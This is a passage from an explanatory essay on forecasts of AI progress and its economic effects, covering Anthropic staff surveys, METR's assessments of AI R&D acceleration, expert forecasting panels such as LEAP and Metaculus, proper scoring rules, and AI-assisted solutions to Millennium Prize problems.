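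The staff's answers about the wider economy deserve less weight. Most of them expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most US workers expected about 8% or less. It was 4.2% when the results came out. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was nearly the same. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups don't seem to have different theories of the labor market. If so, the staff's unemployment forecast mostly reflects their forecast of AI capabilities, not special knowledge about employment. Staff also didn't equate capability with replacement, since 95% of them expected Anthropic's headcount to grow within a year, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

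Sacher and colleagues also fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model to calculate the growth those answers implied. For 2030, the median was 5.4% for US adults and 17.1% for staff, compared with actual US growth of 2.2% in the previous year. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference. These figures depend on the model as well as the answers, so they don't show that a typical employee would have predicted 17% growth if asked directly.

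### Company and academic researchers in interviews

Interviews can show why insiders expect rapid progress, which a poll may not. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asking for the reasons behind their views. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

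The interviews were about AI systems that automate AI research. Field and colleagues defined these broadly, as systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", so that participants could describe what they had in mind. This broad definition makes agreement easier, since a good coding assistant might already meet it.

Seventeen of the 25 participants described a similar path, in which AI would first speed up researchers' coding, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and eventually run whole research cycles. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but 16 transcripts contain technical doubts about whether this would lead to explosive growth. Eleven participants brought up limits on computing power, and five brought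 up limits on data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

Few participants gave dates for their expectations. One company researcher did, using a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. The researcher assumed that this length would double every four months and that reaching 40 hours might take another five doublings. Five doublings would take 20 months, until about the spring of 2027, and would increase a length of one to two hours to between 32 and 64 hours.

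Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. But views varied within both groups. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher objected to the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected something much more gradual. A PhD student doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, but expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within a year or two.

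Participants in each group had explanations for why the other was wrong. A former company researcher said that people inside the labs remember that the objections of two and four years ago failed. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talking about an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot. Company participants acknowledged that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs, and skeptics pointed out that labs have to impress investors. All of these explanations could be true without settling which group has the better forecast.

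The size of the split is also uncertain. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and didn't choose them at random. They found some participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, so the academics had probably thought about the subject more than most of their colleagues. A random sample might have shown a wider gap. Ten participants came through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from a training program for AI safety research, which may help explain why so many were worried. The counts are rough too. In the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use, but in the results section, the figure is half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question.

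### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has used its employees' judgments as evidence that a model is safe to deploy. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The reasoning is that a model that can't do the most junior job on a research team can't do the whole team's work, so it can't set off runaway progress by itself.

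This question is about a model the respondents were already using, not a forecast for 2030, so they ought to be fairly good at answering it. But METR, which reviewed this part of the risk report, concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticized the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

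Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 employees at random and all of them had said no, the sample is so small that up to about 17% of the staff could still have thought the answer was yes (at the 95% confidence level). That minority might include the people who knew best how to use the model. A missing answer also matters, because someone who finds the question hard to answer may be closer to a yes than the colleagues who quickly said no.

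The wording is also ambiguous. "Replace an entry-level researcher" could mean doing every part of the job unaided, or doing enough of it that the team would no longer hire one. Coarse answer options also hide how close a respondent is to changing their mind. Another staff questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asked what percentage of an employee's work involved AI, in bands of 20 points, so a rise from 41% to 59% would not have shown up.

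METR also objected to the argument itself, because AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace a researcher, and this could be dangerous too. METR accepted the risk report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. It relied on its own evaluations, which suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development in key domains, and on the absence of public reports of the model automating any of those domains. The lack of public reports is weak evidence because companies can keep such results private, but METR's evaluations don't depend on what Anthropic's staff believe.

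### Self-reports and measured speed

METR distrusted the survey partly because its own research had shown how badly people can judge AI's effect on their work. In a randomized trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on real tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterward that it had made them about 20% faster.

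The tools in that trial are now nearly two years old, so it is weak evidence about whether AI slows developers down today. The misjudgment is more likely to have lasted than the slowdown, because people who use AI for a task still can't see how long it would have taken without it. METR knew of no other study that had compared self-reports with an experiment in the same people. Trials, including one that METR ran in late 2025, are also hard to make fair, because people choose different tasks when they have AI and it isn't obvious which tasks to compare.

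METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and distinguished speed from value, which earlier surveys had tended to mix up. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value is how much more useful the person's work has become. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but this adds little value if the project barely needed a dashboard.

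The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. On one of the value questions, respondents also gave figures for other years:

- 1.3 times for March 2025, looking back
- 2 times for March 2026
- 2.5 times for March 2027, as a forecast

They therefore expected the gain to grow more slowly in the coming year than it had in the past year. METR plans to repeat the survey with the same people, which would let it compare their forecast with what they later report.

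Even the value figures appear to be too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. The sample isn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

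The survey also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools, and the median answer was 29% of their salary for one month of access. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the benefit of an employee's extra work goes mainly to the employer. It suggests actually taking away people's access for a month with some probability, so that their answers would have real consequences.

### From staff polls to benchmark trends

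Anthropic went on polling its staff. The system card for its Mythos model, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks, reported a Slack poll of 130 people. But its later documents also estimate how much faster its models are improving than before. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

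These estimates can also be sensitive to wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

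METR then spent 11 weeks investigating the question inside Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models.

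In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

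That second effect can be large. Suppose that half of the time it takes to improve a model is spent on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on training runs that take as long as before. The whole process then takes 1/2 + 1/24, or about 54%, of the original time. The employees could therefore be right about their own work even though the company improves its models only about 1.85 times as fast.

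The two numbers also have different baselines. The employees compared themselves with having no AI, while METR compared Anthropic's progress with a period when its staff already used AI. But this can't account for most of the difference, because even if AI had already doubled everyone's productivity by October 2025, the Slack polls would imply a further sixfold gain since then.

### Inside knowledge and its biases

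People at the AI labs had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up, and they had the direction right before outsiders could check it. The METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration became clear only after METR added the unreleased models, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

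Outsiders still can't check most of the evidence. METR reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His reasons are understandable, but they mean that insiders often can't share the best evidence for their forecasts, and outsiders have to decide how much to trust those forecasts without seeing it.

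Fear of disclosure can also affect how people answer. Field and colleagues promised their participants anonymity and let them review their quotes before publication. By contrast, employees who fill in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* give their name in the first item and their team in a later one. Someone who thinks a project is failing, or that a model is more dangerous than the company admits, may be less frank on a survey that identifies them.

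Employees also have money at stake. Anthropic pays its staff partly in equity, and it went public on November 19, 2026, about a month after publishing the expectations survey. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* reports that the company's filing for investors implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, based on the economic value of the world's knowledge workers. An employee who believes that AI will soon do most knowledge work has a reason to think their shares are worth more. Because people more easily believe things that would make them rich, employees' survey answers could be biased even if they are sincere.

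But insiders also say things that don't obviously help to sell shares. Four days before the stock market debut, Palisade Research published an interview with Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher at Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* reports that Lin expected broadly superhuman AI around the end of 2027, thought it very likely that nearly everyone would eventually become permanently unemployable, and wanted AI companies to slow their research to about a quarter of its current pace. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) mentions other Anthropic insiders who had publicly warned that AI could end humanity this decade. Such warnings could still help the company, because a product powerful enough to be dangerous sounds valuable. That motive is a weaker explanation for the requests for a slowdown, which would cost the company money if anyone acted on them.

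The company's actions are harder to interpret. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin has pointed to Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on faster AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated the "Pacing the Frontier" call for a slowdown. Both the spending and the warnings are what one would expect from people who believe that AI is advancing quickly, though critics see hypocrisy in them. They are evidence that the belief is sincere, but it could still be wrong.

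Selection and shared culture may distort the forecasts more than money does, and they are harder to correct for. People who expect AI to change everything are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and once there they work with colleagues who agree. The 1,334 answers are therefore much less informative than 1,334 independent opinions would be.

Former employees could help separate these influences, because they have seen internal evidence but no longer work among believers. They aren't a perfect comparison, because they may still own shares, and people who leave might have been more skeptical to begin with. Field and colleagues interviewed four former employees and found mixed views, but four people are too few to support a conclusion. Surveying the same people when they join a company, while they work there and after they leave would show whether they arrived with their forecasts or changed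 them because of what they learned.

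## Forecasting panels and public forecasting platforms

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys and Anthropic's staff poll lose nothing if their forecasts are wrong. AI Impacts also drew a new sample for each wave, so a shift between waves could come from different respondents rather than changed minds. Forecasting panels and public platforms try to fix both problems. Their organizers give each question a date and resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding whether the event has happened. They survey the same people repeatedly, ask for written reasons, and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

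Resolution criteria can exclude an event that many people would count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median AI expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. With a vaguer rule, the organizers would have had to decide afterward whose forecast was right.

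### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule grades probability forecasts so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what she believes. The best-known one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose Ines thinks there is a 30% chance that the number of US bookkeepers will fall by a fifth by the end of 2030. She could report any of these numbers:

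| Ines reports | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Penalty she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last column weights the two penalties by her real belief. For an honest report of 30%, it is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. For any belief *q* and report *p*, the expected penalty is

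*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

Ines can't change the term *q*(1 − *q*), which reflects her own uncertainty. The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when she reports what she believes.

If the difference were not squared, Ines would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting 0%, so she would do best by claiming to be certain that the event won't happen.

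Prizes can undo the incentive to forecast honestly that a proper scoring rule creates. A contest that pays only the winner encourages bold forecasts, because a cautious and honest forecaster rarely comes first. The Metaculus Cup, a contest on a public forecasting website, reduces this problem by spreading the money. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the human participants in the latest cup shared $5,000 in proportion to their points.

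### Scoring events decades away

Scoring gives forecasters much less incentive to think carefully when the forecast is about 2050. The penalty for a bad forecast is 24 years away, and some of the forecasters will have died by then. In some of the most important scenarios, such as one where AI has made money pointless, nobody will care about the score.

A single outcome is also poor evidence of who forecasts well. If the right probability for Ines's event is 30% and a colleague says 40%, the colleague gets the better score if the event happens, which has a 30% chance. The expected difference in their average scores would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 unrelated questions like this one. Researchers can collect that many results on questions that settle within months, but not on questions that take 25 years.

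Good forecasters have therefore earned their reputations on questions that resolve much sooner. The Hindustan Times article describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but 300 days is much shorter than the time until 2050.

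The same limit applies to AI forecasters. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes that such systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but he considers it an open problem how far their success carries over to other kinds.

### LEAP's panel and its forecasts about work

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey it every month for three years. The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. According to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters had finished a year of a US intelligence agency's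 forecasting tournament in the top 2%. In the first three survey waves, participants wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts.

Many of LEAP's questions about work concern adoption, unlike those in the AI Impacts surveys. In the first waves, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024, while the public expected 10%. Experts expected driverless cars to make 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. They also expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued, which implies slower hiring across the sector rather than mass layoffs.

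The four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts. When the institute compared them in pairs on each question, 32 of the 408 differences (7.8%) were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This does not necessarily contradict the gap between Anthropic's staff and everyone else, because most of the industry panelists were not insiders. Only 20 of the 76 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

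LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares two sets of answers, given about nine months apart, on how important AI will be by 2040. Participants answered on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individual forecasts changed by more than a point, with 15% of participants moving up by that much and 11% moving down.

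### AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100

The same wave, LEAP's eighth, ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile worker on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

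LEAP's panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Panelists also estimated when this agreement would come, if it ever does, and the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

It would be easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. But the date assumes that the agreement comes before 2100, and the median expert gives that only an 80% chance. Multiplying by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

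| By | Experts' forecast, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these numbers, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The calculation is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The result is more cautious than one might expect from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047. LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet in some ways, since it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. It is harder to meet in others, since the system must be on sale and must beat very good workers rather than typical ones. A majority of a panel must also agree that the system exists, which could happen years after it first does.

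### Questions that the panel's own opinion settles

There is no official statistic on whether AGI exists, so LEAP uses its panelists' later opinion to settle the question, a method researchers call intersubjective resolution. This lets the institute score forecasts of things too vague to measure, but forecasters have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology. It's also unclear who would vote on forecasts for very distant dates, because LEAP is a three-year project.

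This method led to a dispute over a question in LEAP's first wave. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it outdoes any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute's 2025 report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

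A candidate who is predicted to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning, so it is a mistake to read a share of votes as a probability. Yarrow Bouchard spotted this error in the LEAP survey, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, works through how it affects the numbers.

An expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance might expect 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't (figures adapted from titotal's). LEAP scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is the average vote share she expects, 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If LEAP used absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, which also differs from the 23% chance she gives rapid progress.

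Working backward from the experts' answers to their own probabilities is less reliable. If they understood the question and shared her view of the panel, an average answer of 23% would imply that they gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance. But if they misread the question and gave their own probability, they gave it a 23% chance. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread it, and he is unlikely to be the only one, since the question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages. We can't tell from the answers who misread it.

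The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But it defended asking about the panel, arguing that a direct question about "rapid progress" can't be scored because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, an economist who works on LEAP, also argued that it is useful to separate a stubborn person's own view from his forecast of what his peers will say. titotal replied that one question can't do this, because someone who predicts an even chance of a "rapid" verdict may think that rapid progress is as likely as not, or that the panelists will vote at random.

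Karger also said the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, which is fair, as the report covered 18 questions. But this was the question closest to asking whether AI will soon transform the world, so readers were likely to quote it. titotal suggests asking people directly for their own probability and adding a question about the panel that can be scored. That seems clearly better, and it would take little extra time for people who have already read three pages of scenarios.

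Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress. It includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and respondents had no slower option. One of the report's authors answered that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. If so, respondents disagreed about the present as well as the future, and the scenario question mixes the two.

Wave 8's AGI question avoids the worst of these problems because it asks for the probability of a majority rather than the size of a vote, but its answers still combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panelists.

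### Economists' forecasts under three scenarios

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) also used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, but asked respondents for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one the best match. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts were paid $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it, so the researchers reweighted the economists by experience and region to match those they had invited.

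Economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance on average, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters were a little more skeptical, giving the slow scenario 45.0% and the rapid one 12.6%. The public gave the rapid scenario 18.1%, but every group thought it was the least likely.

The researchers then asked for conditional forecasts, which predict one thing assuming another happens. One of their main questions was about the US labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

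| Median forecast of participation | 2030, overall | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

A person's overall forecast should be the average of her conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each scenario is. The economists' forecasts of annual growth up to 2030 pass this test. Their median forecasts were 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid. Weighted by the scenario probabilities, these average just under 2.5%, and the economists' overall forecast was 2.5%. The overall forecast looks unremarkable partly because they thought the rapid scenario so unlikely.

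Conditional forecasts also give a rough estimate of how many people AI would push out of the labor force. Under rapid progress, economists expected participation to fall by 7 percentage points by 2050, from 62% in February 2026. Under slow progress, they expected it to fall by 2.8 points, mostly because the population is aging. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. That is about 11 million of 270 million adults, which they round down to 10 million.

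But a conditional forecast doesn't show that the condition causes the outcome. Alexander's example is the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. That chance could be high because an economic slump would both help the Democrats and hurt the market. Likewise, a world with rapid AI progress may differ from one with slow progress in other ways, such as fewer wars or more investment. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem in general terms.

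The medians also hide a lot of uncertainty. The economists' pooled forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress put about a seventh of the probability on participation below 45%. The economists were less worried about unemployment. Even under rapid progress, their median forecast for 2030 was 6%, less than half of what most of Anthropic's staff expected.

The forecasters' written reasons mostly concern adoption. Economists made the same comparison with electrification as Sarma and colleagues, and they also mentioned shortages of energy and chips. But the researchers themselves say the forecasts may also be too close to the past because the survey displayed historical data prominently.

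LEAP's experts expect somewhat larger effects on growth than the economists in the earlier study. In the tenth wave, from June and July 2026, the median expert forecast 5% annual growth in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The economists forecast 3.5% for the US in the late 2040s under rapid progress, and the AI specialists in the same study forecast 5.3%.

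### Disagreement about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are. They first separated the variation within a scenario from the variation between scenarios. They then divided each part into one forecaster's own uncertainty and disagreement among forecasters. For the participation rate, the results were:

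| Source of variation | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| A forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| A forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about AI progress accounts for almost none of the variation in the forecasts, as a rough calculation shows. A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If one economist at 6.7% and another at 20% agree that participation in 2050 would be 4.2 points lower under rapid progress than otherwise, their overall forecasts differ by 13.3% of 4.2 points. That is about half a point, compared with a standard deviation of 6.7 points in the pooled forecasts.

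The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement about economics. This probably doesn't change the conclusion. The economists' growth forecasts for 2030 were only 0.6 percentage points apart in the two scenarios, so even wide disagreement about which to expect would explain only one or two percent of the variation in growth forecasts, compared with the 16% explained by disagreement about growth within a scenario.

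The vagueness of the rapid scenario is a bigger concern. One economist may picture AI that barely meets the description while another pictures something far more capable, and the method would count the resulting difference as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small. In their written reasons, people who departed from the scenarios usually did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. The researchers also concede that their sample may not include people with the most extreme expectations.

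The finding therefore applies best to disagreements among economists. It may not apply to the gap between economists and insiders, since the differences between Anthropic's staff and the public fit Cunningham's position better.

### Metaculus's forecasts of employment

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* asks how many Americans will have jobs, and in which occupations. Anyone can register and take part. Five professional forecasters, whom the company chose for their accuracy and clear reasoning, also contribute and must explain their numbers. By mid-October 2026 the median forecasts for total US employment, compared with 2025, were:

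- 1% higher in 2027
- 0.5% lower in 2030
- 4% lower in 2035

When Metaculus launched the hub, the 2035 forecast was a fall of about 3%, while the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected growth of about 3% over the decade.

At the launch, forecasters expected the largest declines among software developers, financial specialists and sales representatives for services. They expected more jobs for registered nurses, restaurant servers and schoolteachers, though the hub now shows a mild decline for teachers. They forecast that the most vulnerable occupations would shrink by 17.2% by 2035 and the least vulnerable would grow by 4.6%. Metaculus averages the three occupational categories with the lowest forecasts to get the first figure and the three with the highest to get the second, so the two are bound to be far apart.

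The forecasts for occupations often match research on exposure, which estimates how much of a job AI could help with or do. Teachers and warehouse workers are exceptions. Teachers' work is highly exposed, but forecasters think parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. Warehouse work has low exposure to language models, but forecasters expect robots to take over some of it by 2035. In Karger and colleagues' study, economists' predictions of which occupations would grow by 2030 showed no relationship with exposure.

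Metaculus combines forecasts with a recency-weighted median, which gives newer forecasts more weight. Suppose three people forecast the change in employment by 2035. One said −1% last year, another said −2% six months ago, and a third said −8% yesterday. The ordinary median is −2%. If the weights are 1, 2 and 4, the newest forecast has more than half the total weight, so the median becomes −8%. Real questions have more forecasters, so one person usually matters much less. This method keeps the result current, but the published number can move because of who happened to forecast recently.

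The professional forecasters disagree about how quickly employers will replace people. Ľuboš Saloky forecast a fall of about 11% by 2035, including workers who give up looking for a job. Patrick Molgaard thinks the losses may come more slowly than AI's abilities would suggest. He notes that the number of people who processed photographs took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though digital cameras had made most of the work obsolete.

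Most of the hub's questions don't mention AI, so the decline that forecasters expect could also come from a recession or lower immigration. Metaculus attributes most of it to AI, partly because the Bureau's official projection accounts for an aging population and still shows growth. That comparison is some evidence for AI's role, but the forecasters may also disagree with the Bureau about other things. Metaculus has therefore asked for employment forecasts that assume AI stops improving at roughly its 2026 level, and plans to publish the results in a later update.

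## Past forecasts compared with what happened

Some forecasts of individual AI achievements, test scores and company revenues have now reached their target dates, and several groups have compared them with the outcomes. Nobody can yet do this for forecasts of US employment in 2035.

### Calibration

One outcome is weak evidence of who forecasts well, but the evidence is stronger when two forecasts are far apart. Suppose Lars gave an event a 20% chance, Priya gave it 60%, and it happened. The outcome was three times as likely under Priya's forecast as under Lars's, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favor Priya by three to one. After five unrelated events like this, the odds would be 243 to one.

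A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply, so that about a fifth of the events she gives a 20% chance happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, and a calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. Someone who gives every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Her average Brier penalty is 0.21. Someone else gives 60 of the events a 10% chance, and 6 of them happen. He gives the other 40 a 60% chance, and 24 happen. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his average penalty is only 0.15.

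Past forecasts about AI are harder to judge because the events they predict are usually related. A better training method can raise scores on every benchmark at once, so ten failed forecasts may come from a single mistake.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By the summer of 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a long-standing open problem of this kind by 2050, the latest such date for any of the survey's 39 tasks.

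The LEAP panel answered a similar question in August and September 2025 about whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

Panelists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Press coverage later suggested that he meant the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. One expert on the other side cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from having anything serious to say about any of the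 problems.

OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8, 2026. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how around 10,000 AI agents, working together, proved that a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, even when the force on it is smooth. The agents took 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours turning their argument into a proof that a computer could check. Hassabis had forecast that this problem would be solved, but his date was about two months too early and he expected a different company to solve it.

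The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved next, on November 20. The Hindustan Times reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that independent experts confirmed the proof the next day. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

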